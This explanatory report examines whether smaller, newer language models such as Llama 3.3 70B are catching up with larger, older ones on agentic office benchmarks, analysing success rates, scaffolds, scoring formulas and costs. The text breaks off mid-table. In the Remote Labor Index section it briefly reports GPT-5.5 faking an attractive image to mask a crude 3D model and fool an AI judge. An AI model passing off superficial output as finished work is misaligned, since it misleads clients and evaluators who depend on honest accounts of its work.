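# Are smaller, newer AI models catching up with larger, older ones on agentic tasks?

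## The question and the terms it needs

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on simulated office work and suggested that smaller models "begin to catch up in agent performance". The evidence came from two Meta models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, completed 6.9% of the benchmark's 175 tasks, on par with the older Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and cost much more to run.

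A model's size determines what hardware can run it. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes and the 70-billion-parameter model 140. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the larger model needs at least eleven chips just to hold its parameters, and the smaller one needs two. Both are open-weight models, meaning people can download the parameters and run them on their own machines. If a 70-billion-parameter model can now do work that used to take 405 billion parameters, many more people can run an agent of that quality.

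Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 followed on 6 December 2024 in the 70-billion size only. This report calls each numbered release in a developer's series a generation, and compares smaller models with larger ones from earlier generations.

Both models are well out of date. In its database entry *Llama 3.1-405B*, the research group Epoch AI gives the 405-billion-parameter model a score of 128 on a general capability index, on which the best model scores 173. It ranks 169th of 248 models, down from 2nd of 67 at its release. In December 2026 the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at a given date, includes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Their order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Astra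 first on a set of 206 professional tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, put OpenAI second on its own index. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly rankings report from the Chinese news site IT之家, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first and Fable 5.2 seventh for the week of 16 November on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers.

### Models, training and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. Larger models have more layers and use more numbers to represent each token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that passes each token through 32 layers and represents it as 4,096 numbers, and a 405-billion-parameter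 model that has 126 layers and uses 16,384 numbers.

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. All the Llama models above are dense, a design the Llama Team chose because it keeps training stable. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into parallel blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. One example is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026. It has 512 experts and uses 10 of them for each token, plus one that all tokens share. In its name, "2.4T" is the total number of parameters, 2.4 trillion, and "A95B" means that 95 billion of them, about 4%, are active for any one token.

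A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it occupies, and its active parameter count determines roughly how much computation each token takes. The two counts are equal for a dense model, but they can differ by a factor of twenty or more for a mixture-of-experts model, so one model can be smaller than another by one count but not by the other.

Developers train a model in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which for Llama 3.1 405B was 15.6 trillion tokens. Post-training is all the training after that. The Llama Team ran it in several rounds, first fine-tuning the model on examples of instructions with good responses, then adjusting it toward the responses that people preferred. Post-training matters a good deal for agents because it is where the Llama Team taught the models to use tools. It also doesn't change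 the parameter count, so a developer can post-train an existing pre-trained model again with better examples and release a more capable model of the same size.

Many recent models also produce reasoning tokens, text that a model generates for itself before it answers or acts. Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, does this by default, and a user can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or extra high. The parameters are identical at every setting, but the amount of computation is not. (Less reasoning is not always cheaper, either: Qwen warns that in long agent tasks low effort can lead to failures and retries, which may use more tokens overall.)

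An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It acts through tools, receives the results and acts again. The model card that accompanies Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives a very simple example. A user asks for the temperature in Paris. The model doesn't have this information, so it outputs the name of a weather function and the place, "Paris, France". Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result, 22.0, to the conversation. The model then runs again on the longer text and can answer. An agent that does office work repeats this cycle with a browser, a command line and a chat program. The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested took almost 27 steps per task on average.

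The scaffold, which some developers call the harness, is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, the memory of earlier steps and the standing instructions, and it can matter as much as the model. Xu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in two scaffolds and measured a success rate of 8.6% in OpenHands and 4.0% in OWL RolePlay. OpenHands runs a single agent from start to finish. OWL RolePlay passes browsing to a second agent, which often ran out of steps and, when the main agent sent it back to work, failed to pick up where it had stopped. Changing only the scaffold roughly doubled the success rate, so a comparison between two models means little unless both ran in the same scaffold.

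### What parameter count alone would predict

If all you know about two models is their parameter counts, the larger one is probably better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss falls as a power law with its size, its training data and the computation spent on training, across more than seven orders of magnitude. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. Researchers average it over many tokens.

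Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, write the relation as

L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constants a, b, α and β are positive, and researchers find them by training a series of models and fitting the curve to the results. Because N carries a negative exponent, a larger N shrinks the first term while the second stays put, and the loss falls.

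*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, attaches a meaning to each term. The one with N is error from limited capacity: a small network cannot represent all the regularities in its training text, and a larger one can represent more of them. The one with D is error from limited data. Either can be the bottleneck. Extra text does little for a network with too few parameters to absorb it, and extra parameters do little when there is not enough text to train them. (Some versions of the formula add a constant, for the part of the loss that neither more parameters nor more data will remove.)

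Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens and Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion, so the data term is nearly the same for both, but N is 5.8 times as large for the 405B model. With an illustrative α of 0.3, the larger model's capacity term would be about 59% of the smaller model's. On size alone, the older model should perform clearly better.

Within one generation, larger models score higher. Meta lists scores on nine benchmarks for the three Llama 3.1 models, and the scores rise with size on all nine. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the smallest model scores 48.3, the middle one 66.4 and the largest 73.3.

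But researchers typically fit the formula while holding everything else constant, including the architecture and the training data, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out. The constants therefore describe one training recipe. Cleaner data or a different architecture puts a model on another curve, and the formula doesn't predict how the curves of two recipes compare. Even the Llama 3.1 models don't strictly share one recipe, because the Llama Team used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. In addition, the formula predicts loss rather than finished work, and a model that is slightly better at predicting text can still click the wrong button partway through a task.

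So Llama 3.3 matching a model almost six times its size does not refute the scaling laws, because two models with the same number of parameters can differ in their training data, their training method, and how much they reason before acting. Whether small models are catching up depends on how fast those differences accumulate. Xiao and colleagues express them as a single number, capability density, which is the size a reference model would need to reach the same score, divided by the model's actual size.

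### Three things that "catching up" can mean

People use the phrase for three separate claims, and the evidence for each looks different.

The most modest claim is that models of a given size improve from generation to generation. Comparing Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B tests this, as does comparing Qwen3.6-27B with Qwen3.8-27B, which Qwen released on 22 April and 14 August 2026 respectively. Qwen reports that the newer model scored 73.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, up from 63.4 for the older one. Parameter count cannot explain this rise, because it is the same for both models.

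Comparing Llama 3.3 with Llama 3.1 405B addresses a separate question, whether a small new model matches a large old one. More recently, Alibaba Cloud reported that Qwen3.6-27B beat Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model two months older with almost fifteen times as many total parameters, on four coding benchmarks. It won by one point on SWE-bench Verified (77.2 against 76.2), which consists of real software problems, and by 18 points on SkillsBench (48.2 against 30.0). Which of the two models is smaller depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. The older model has 397 billion parameters but only 17 billion active ones, so Qwen3.6-27B takes up much less memory even though it has more active parameters.

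A match of this sort is also easier than it sounds, because the old model doesn't change after its release. If small models keep improving at all, one will probably pass it eventually, so the interesting question is how long that takes.

The most ambitious claim is that small models are closing the gap to the current frontier, which is also improving. For example, over one year the best small model might go from completing 10% of a benchmark's tasks to completing 30%, while the frontier goes from 30% to 60%. Small models would have tripled their success rate, and the newest one would match the best model of any size from a year before, but the gap would have grown from 20 percentage points to 30. A writer who reported only the first two results would leave most readers believing that the gap had shrunk.

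Testing this last claim requires scores for a small model and a frontier model at one date, and for another such pair at a later date. Published comparisons often lack one of these four scores. On DeepSWE 1.1, an agentic coding benchmark, Qwen3.6-27B scored 13.3 and Qwen3.8-27B, a model of the same size, scored 42.2. In August 2026 Qwen listed a score of 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark, about 31 points above Qwen3.8-27B. Neither of Qwen's two model cards gives a score for the best model available in April, so they can't show whether the gap had narrowed since then. Developers of closed frontier models also don't usually publish parameter counts, so one can measure how far a small model trails those models but not how much smaller it is.

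The Llama result in Xu and colleagues compares a new small model with an old large one. Llama 3.3 was still far behind the frontier, completing 6.9% of the tasks, while the best model they ran in the same version of OpenHands completed 24.0%. They also write that open-weight models are closing the gap to proprietary ones, but "open-weight" describes who can download a model, not how large it is. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is open-weight and has about 34 times as many parameters as Llama 3.3.

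## How workplace benchmarks score an agent

A success rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent completes in full. The highest that Xu and colleagues published is 30.3%, or 53 of 175 tasks, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model dates from 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026. The procedure still matters because the Llama scores come from it too. Benchmarks also differ greatly in what they count as completing a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 83.0 on one set of professional tasks and 38.9 on another.

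### A simulated software company

The TheAgentCompany benchmark puts the agent to work in an invented software firm. The agent gets a sandboxed computer with a browser, a code editor and a Linux terminal, and access to four internal websites. The firm keeps its code and technical wiki on GitLab, its files and office documents on OwnCloud, its task lists and schedules on Plane, and its chat channels on RocketChat. All four are open-source programs that anyone can install and reset to the same starting state, so a model released years later can be tested on the same company and files. RocketChat is used in the most tasks (79), followed by GitLab (71), OwnCloud (70) and Plane (17). Many tasks need more than one site.

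A language model plays the firm's 17 other employees, each with a name, a job and a list of responsibilities. In one task, the agent must arrange a meeting between two coworkers by messaging both, learning that one is free on Wednesday and Thursday and the other only on Thursday, and proposing a time on Thursday. Xu and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play every employee in every run (one attempt by an agent at all the tasks), so all the agents dealt with the same staff. They checked the 41 tasks that involve coworkers, found one conversation that had gone wrong because of an ambiguous role description, and fixed the problem.

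To decide what work the firm should do, the researchers used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. They multiplied the number of people in each occupation by its median salary to estimate the work's rough total value, then looked at occupations with high totals, such as general managers, registered nurses, software developers and financial managers. They dropped nursing and other jobs that require a lot of physical work. A software company suited the remaining jobs because it also needs managers, finance staff and human resources. The researchers drew the individual tasks from O*NET's lists, their own work experience and brainstorming with language models.

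Building all this took 20 students, engineers and project managers more than two months and about 3,000 person-hours. Whoever built a task had to show with screenshots that a correct solution earned full marks. Someone who had built none of the tasks checked that the points were consistent across them.

The mix of tasks affects the headline figure. Software engineering accounts for 69 tasks, human resources for 29, project management for 28, administration for 15, data science for 14, finance for 12 and other work for 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 38% of the software tasks but only one of the 12 finance tasks. If every department counted equally, its success rate would be 23% instead of 30%. (Most people would find it easier to fill in a spreadsheet or chase a colleague for information than to write software, but agents fail at the office chores more often.)

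### From instruction to score

In one finance task, the agent fills in a section of IRS Form 6765, which US companies use to claim a tax credit for research. The instruction points it to a file of company finances on OwnCloud, a file of research wages on its own machine, and the official guidance for the form. The agent has to message the finance director, David Wong, about the questions that are ambiguous. It then saves the completed form under a given file name.

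The task has two checkpoints. One, worth 5 points, tests whether all 16 answers in the section are correct. The other, worth 3, tests whether the agent contacted the right director about the two ambiguous questions. The agent completes the task only if it passes both. Xu and colleagues also compute a partial score, which gives credit for unfinished work:

partial score = 0.5 × (points won / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passes every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

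An agent that guesses the ambiguous answers correctly but never writes to Wong earns 5 of the 8 points. Its partial score is 0.5 × 5/8 = 0.3125, and the task counts as a failure even though the form is right. An agent that writes to Wong but makes a mistake on the form gets 0.5 × 3/8 = 0.1875. An agent that earns all 8 points gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. No score between 0.5 and 1 is possible, because an agent gets the second 0.5 only if it earns every point.

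An agent can also earn partial credit on some checkpoints. In a project-management task, an agent that copies a code repository but fails to run the required script on it gets 1 point out of 2.

The same formula holds for averages over all the tasks, so we can use it to calculate the average share of points an agent won. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average partial score of 39.3% and a success rate of 30.3%, so it won an average of 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3% of the points per task. On the tasks it didn't complete, it won only about a quarter of the points, so most of its failures didn't come at the last step.

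Most of the checks are short Python programs. In a task to set up the JanusGraph database, the checks test whether the agent copied the code (1 point), built the program (3 points) and started a server that answers web requests (2 points). Other checks inspect the chat messages or the pages the agent visited.

Written work is harder to check this way, so in 51 of the 175 tasks a language model can decide some of the points. A program looks for expected keywords, and where that isn't enough, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the work with a rubric or a reference answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the agents tested, so in its own runs it did the work, simulated the colleagues and marked part of the result. Xu and colleagues consider the risk small because the judge mostly extracts and classifies simple information, and it doesn't mark the other 124 tasks.

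The results also include steps and cost. A step is one call to the language model. The cost of a task is the number of input and output tokens multiplied by the developer's price for each type, with no discount for text the model has already processed. Because the agent's history goes back into the model at every step, later steps tend to cost more than earlier ones.

A low step count or a low cost can have several causes. GPT-4o averaged only 15 steps per task, at $1.29, partly because it gave up early on tasks it couldn't do. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 40 steps, sometimes because it was stuck in a loop, but still cost only $0.79 per task because its tokens were cheap.

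### What else goes into a score

The scaffold may not be the only reason GPT-4o completed about half as many tasks in OWL RolePlay as in OpenHands. Xu and colleagues label the OWL RolePlay row "GPT-4o & o3-mini" in their detailed tables, so a second OpenAI model apparently did some of the work. OWL RolePlay did much worse at project management, completing 3.6% of tasks against 17.9% for GPT-4o in OpenHands, but it completed two of the 29 human-resources tasks, where GPT-4o in OpenHands completed none.

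Xu and colleagues also changed versions of OpenHands, running their earlier models in 0.14.2 but needing 0.28.1 for newer ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 24.0% to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30.3% may therefore come from the newer version of OpenHands. Both Llama models ran in the older version, so the change doesn't affect the comparison between them.

There is no human score to compare with any of these. People tested every task to make sure that it was possible, but a single task can take from ten minutes to several hours, and Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to have enough qualified people attempt all 175. A competent employee might well fail some tasks under the same rules, for example by forgetting to message David Wong, but nobody knows how many.

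The tasks are also fairly straightforward for office work. They are well-scoped administrative and coding tasks with definite goals, which makes automatic checking possible. Xu and colleagues caution that they do not cover all the work in any occupation, so a high score would not show that an agent could take over a whole job.

### Later benchmarks with other rules

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals choose between a model's work and a human expert's. Evaluators for the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) decide whether a paying client would accept the work. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) grades work with chains of yes-or-no criteria, and *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) relies mostly on programs that check the agent's files. The top Remote Labor Index score below comes from the Center for AI Safety's July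 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. All the scores are for models older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the score counts | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | Tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint | 30.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| GDPval | 1,320, of which 220 are public | Comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties with an expert's | 83.0% (GPT-5.4) |
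| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Projects that a reasonable client would accept | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| JobBench | 130, of which 65 form the main set | Weighted rubrics in which the work meets every criterion | 45.9 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490, of which 150 are public | Tasks with full marks | 24.0% (GPT-5.5) |

The tasks in GDPval come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. A grader from the occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. One comparison takes over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI had each model attempt each of the 220 public tasks three times and gave every attempt to three graders, for 1,980 comparisons per model. The best model in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

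Graders who judge by preference can take everything into account, including things nobody thought to put in a checklist, but presentation also affects their scores. When Patwardhan and colleagues added a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files and view them as images before submitting them, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and the comparison wasn't perfectly blind because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

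A tie counts in the model's favour, so at a score of 50% the expert's work is still better in half of the comparisons. A model can also win a comparison with work that is too flawed to use, because the score only reflects how the two pieces of work compare.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete freelance projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. Mazeika and colleagues bought finished projects from freelancers, including 3D models, animations, floor plans and data analyses, along with the client's brief and input files. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and score it 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, 2 if it is acceptable and as good as the freelancer's, and 3 if it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Three evaluators vote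 on each project and agree about 94% of the time, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics but abandoned them because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. For example, a logo can be ugly even if it has the right colours, size and file format.

In October 2025, the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored close to 50% on GDPval. Both benchmarks count work that is at least as good as a professional's, so the gap is probably due more to the tasks than to the scoring rules. GDPval has more documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index has far more design, video and audio.

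Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% by July 2026. Agents originally had a budget of $30 per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, and added another agent that criticises the work and sends it back for revision. These changes also improved results, but there is no separate figure for their effect.

The July update also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. The judge was an agent that opened the files in real applications, and its developers tuned it on four older models until it matched their combined human-judged rate of 3.3%. But it greatly overrated newer models, scoring GPT-5.5 at 17.9% when human evaluators gave it 6.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8% when they gave it 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only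 someone who opened the 3D model would have seen how crude it was. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. However, because it overrated newer models more than older ones, its scores make progress look faster than it is, which is a serious fault in a study of whether models are catching up.

JobBench depends on a judge of this kind, though for narrower questions. Li and colleagues chose 35 occupations in which workers said they wanted to hand tasks over to AI, and built tasks around cluttered and sometimes contradictory files. Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria on average, tied to particular numbers, facts or professional judgements and grouped into rubrics. A rubric earns its weight only if the work meets every criterion in it:

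task score = (total weight of the rubrics passed in full) / (total weight of all rubrics)

Suppose a task has one rubric with weight 3 and another with weight 2. An agent that met every criterion in the first but missed one in the second would get no credit for the second, so it would score 3/5, or 0.6. Small errors can therefore lower a score a lot. An agent that had a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the rest, would pass a ten-criterion rubric only about 60% of the time.

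The default judge is xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, whose average scores stay within 0.7 points of those from the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests the cheaper judge is an adequate substitute, but it is weaker evidence that either judge is accurate, since both could make the same mistakes. GPT-5.4 scores 83.0 on GDPval and 38.9 on JobBench, a gap that reflects JobBench's harder files and all-or-nothing rubrics.

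Some benchmarks also measure consistency across attempts. *ShellBench* (2026) notes that APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work, reports Pass^8. By the usual convention, this counts a task only if the agent succeeds on all eight attempts. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 17% of tasks.

Agents' Last Exam is closest in design to TheAgentCompany. Experts contributed projects they had already done for work, and engineers wrote a program to score each one between 0 and 1. Most of these programs have a gate. In a task to prepare instructions for a milling machine, for instance, the program first tests whether the cutting tool would collide with anything. If it would, the score is 0, however good the rest is. Otherwise, the program measures how accurate the finished part would be.

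Sun and colleagues report both the share of tasks with full marks and the mean score, which can differ widely. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold got full marks on 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks, with a mean score of 64.7%. On the hardest group it got full marks on none, but its mean score was 11.2%. A partial score may show that one agent gets further than another even when neither completes any tasks. This matters for small models, whose success rates are more likely to be near zero.

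The two measures can also rank agents differently. In a simpler scaffold that Sun and colleagues wrote, GPT-5.5 had higher mean scores than in Codex on all three groups of tasks, but a slightly lower share of full marks overall (23.0% against 24.0%).

All five benchmarks give the agent a self-contained piece of work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make this point about GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on such tests to accompany real usefulness, but not to show that an agent can do a whole job, because much of the effort in a job goes into finding out what needs doing.

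### The same model in different scaffolds

The newer benchmarks give better evidence on scaffolds than the single GPT-4o comparison. On JobBench, GPT-5.4 scored 38.9 in Codex, 34.6 in OpenCode and 33.1 in OpenClaw. On Agents' Last Exam, it did better in OpenClaw than in Codex, and by a much wider margin, with full marks on 20.5% of tasks compared with 7.2%. The best scaffold for a model therefore depends on the benchmark. Sun and colleagues estimate that among well-built scaffolds, the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of scaffold.

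The choice of scaffold can still change the result when two models are close. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is presumably the smaller of the two, on the same tasks and with the same judge. The models scored about the same in Claude Code (36.9 for Sonnet and 36.7 for Opus), but in OpenClaw Sonnet trailed by six points, with 30.6 to Opus's 36.6.

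## Llama 3.3 70B against Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.3 completed one task fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. Xu and colleagues give success rates as percentages, but with 175 tasks each percentage can only come from one whole number: 7.4% means 13 tasks and 6.9% means 12. Their breakdown by department adds up to the same counts. These are the results for all five open-weight models:

| Model | Tasks completed (of 175) | Success rate | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
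|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 13 | 7.4% | 14.1% | 22.95 | $3.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 6.9% | 12.8% | 20.93 | $0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 | 5.7% | 11.8% | 23.99 | $1.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 1.7% | 6.5% | 19.18 | $0.83 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 2 | 1.1% | 4.2% | 23.70 | $0.28 |

All five ran in the older OpenHands version, so the differences between them can't come from the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model in that version, completed 42 tasks.

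In the table, Llama 3.3 70B has a score of 12 tasks, compared with 13 for Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost six times its size. Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size as Llama 3.3 and less than five months older, has a score of 3.

Xu and colleagues suggest that smaller models are beginning to catch up, based on the comparison with the 405B model. Their wording is modest and fits the numbers, but showing that the gap has narrowed also requires knowing how far behind smaller models were before. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released on the same day as the 405B model, completed ten fewer tasks than the larger model, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, completed one fewer.

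So the rise from 3 tasks to 12 is better support for their conclusion, although they don't mention it in that passage. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter models also improved, from 2 tasks to 10, which makes it less likely that the improvement was unique to Meta.

The improvement is smaller when measured by partial scores. Llama 3.1 70B scored an average of 11.3% of the points per task, Llama 3.3 70B scored 18.7%, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 20.8%. Llama 3.3 finished four times as many tasks as its predecessor but scored about 1.7 times as many points. An agent has to pass every checkpoint to complete a task, so a moderate improvement at each checkpoint can multiply the number of finished tasks.

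### Similar totals from different tasks

The 405B model completed four software tasks, six in project management, two in human resources and one in the "other" category. Llama 3.3 completed eight software tasks, two in project management and two in human resources. At most eight tasks were completed by both models, so Llama 3.3 failed at least five tasks that the 405B model completed, and completed at least four that the 405B model failed.

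The partial scores by department show the same split. Llama 3.3 is ahead in software, 16.5% to 11.3%, and well behind in project management, 19.8% to 35.6%. On the tasks that use Plane, the firm's task tracker, the 405B model completed five of 17 and Llama 3.3 completed two.

The near-tie therefore depends on the mix of tasks. The benchmark has 69 software tasks and only 28 in project management, which favours Llama 3.3. If every department counted equally, the 405B model would have a success rate of 6.7% and Llama 3.3 only 3.7%. These rates don't establish that the larger model is nearly twice as good, because both models completed very few tasks and a single success in the "other" category supplies 1.8 of the 405B model's 6.7 points.

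Much of the benchmark was also too hard for both models. None of the five open-weight models, including these two, completed any of the 70 tasks that use OwnCloud, or any task in finance, administration or data science. Two agents that fail a task get the same mark however much they differ, so a very hard benchmark pushes weak models' scores together. Partial credit did little to separate them on the OwnCloud tasks, where the 405B model's partial score was 4.5% and Llama 3.3's was 3.8%. Still, the benchmark did separate the two 70B models.

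### What the smaller model saved

An attempt at one task cost an average of $3.21 with Llama 3.1 405B and $0.93 with Llama 3.3 70B, so the older model was about 3.5 times as expensive. One attempt at all 175 tasks would cost about $562 with the older model and $163 with the newer one.

Users also pay for failed attempts, so it is more useful to divide these totals by the number of completed tasks. Each completed task cost about $43 with the 405B model and $14 with Llama 3.3. Llama 3.1 70B was the cheapest of the three per attempt, but it failed so often that each completed task cost about $48. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 15 tasks at $1.29 per attempt, or about $15 per completed task. Xu and colleagues used the 405B model's high cost to argue that open-weight models aren't always the economical choice for agents, but Llama 3.3, which is also open-weight, cost about the same per completed task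 as GPT-4o.

Meta claimed a somewhat larger saving, saying the new model was nearly five times cheaper than the 405B, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases efficiency-optimized Llama 3.3 70B large language model* (2024). The two figures could both be right, because the cost of a task also depends on the number of steps and the hosting company's prices.

Xu and colleagues attribute the saving to the model's smaller size. Size surely matters, but models of the same size can differ widely in cost. The two Qwen models both have 72 billion parameters and took about 24 steps per task, yet an attempt cost more than five times as much with the newer one ($1.53) as with the older one ($0.28). Cost per task is therefore a poor proxy for parameter count.

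### What changed between the two 70B models

Meta's model card for Llama 3.3 compares it with the earlier models on nine benchmarks, none of which involves long tasks like those in the simulated company.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 80.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
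| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 86.9 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| MBPP EvalPlus | Basic Python programming | 86.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 86.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
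| BFCL v2 | Writing correct function calls | 77.5 | 77.3 | 81.1 |

The largest gains are in mathematics, coding and following instructions. Llama 3.3 beats the 405B model on MATH, IFEval and GPQA Diamond and trails it on the other six benchmarks. It improved much less on tests of broad knowledge. Its MMLU score didn't change, and on MMLU-Pro it closed 2.5 points of a 6.9-point gap.

Near the top of its *Llama 3* download page, Meta claims that Llama 3.3 offers "similar performance" to the 405B model, but further down it says that Llama 3.3 approaches the 405B "for some applications". The model card fits the second, more cautious claim.

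Llama 3.3 70B completed four times as many office tasks as Llama 3.1 70B, even though it scored slightly lower on BFCL v2, the only one of the nine benchmarks that tests tool use. One likely reason is that the OpenHands agent acts mostly by writing shell commands and Python code, and controls the browser with a small command language, so skill at coding may matter more there than skill at filling in function calls. The counts by department fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 70B completed one software task and Llama 3.3 completed eight, so software accounts for seven of the nine extra tasks. The explanation is still a guess, because nobody has tested it by changing one skill at a time.

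### Whether post-training explains the whole gain

On the day of the release, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, credited "the latest advancements in post-training techniques including online preference optimization" in a post reproduced in heise online's *Llama 3.3* article. In online preference optimization, the model produces new answers during training and learns from judgements about which are better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a simpler procedure for the earlier models. Meta chose it because more complex reinforcement learning tends to be less stable and harder to scale.

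Al-Dahle didn't say in his post that pre-training stayed the same. The best evidence that it did is Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page on Hugging Face, a website that hosts the model for download. The page lists Llama-3.1-70B as the base model, meaning the pre-trained model from which the new one was made. Meta also released no separate pre-trained version of Llama 3.3. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry notes that no Hugging Face page exists for one, and Meta would have had little reason to publish it if it were identical to the model people already had.

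The training figures agree. The card that Meta published for Llama 3.1 gives 7.0 million GPU-hours for training the 70B model and 39.3 million for all three sizes together. The Llama 3.3 card repeats both numbers. It also gives the same cutoff for the pre-training data, December 2023. A fresh pre-training run would probably have changed at least one of these. (Meta could have copied the old text without updating it, so this is weaker evidence than the named base model.)

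Post-training very probably accounts for the whole difference between the two 70B models, although Meta has never said so outright. The Llama 3.3 card describes the pre-training data as "a new mix" of public online data, without specifying what the mix is newer than. This is some evidence that pre-training changed too, but it is too vague to outweigh the rest of the evidence.

The card lists more than 25 million synthetic examples in the data for that post-training, but doesn't name the model that generated them. If it was the 405B, Llama 3.3 caught up with the larger model partly by training on its output, and anyone who wanted to repeat the result would need a large model first.

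This also limits what the near-tie can show about size. Llama 3.3 had newer post-training than the 405B model. Meta never released a 405B version of Llama 3.3, so nobody knows how much the same post-training would have helped the larger model. It might have gained just as much, in which case size would be as much of an advantage as before, and the near-tie would be due to the 405B model's older training. When the two sizes last appeared in the same generation, the larger one completed 13 tasks and the smaller one 3.

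### The two models in industrial maintenance

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on a different kind of work. The benchmark, mainly from IBM, has 141 requests about industrial equipment such as data-centre chillers. In one, the agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use. The chiller was off, so its power readings are all zero. The correct response is to notice this and explain that there isn't enough data for a forecast.

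A language model coordinates four specialist agents, which handle sensor readings, failure diagnosis, forecasting and maintenance work orders. In the Agent-As-Tool design, the model calls one specialist, reads the result and decides what to do next, much as an agent in OpenHands does. In the Plan-Execute design, the model writes the whole plan first and the software carries it out.

The table gives averages for both designs. The figures for steps and time cover the 99 tasks that need only one specialist. Overlap is a ROUGE-L score, which measures how closely the agent's reasoning or plan matches the words and word order of a reference written in advance.

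| Design and measure | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
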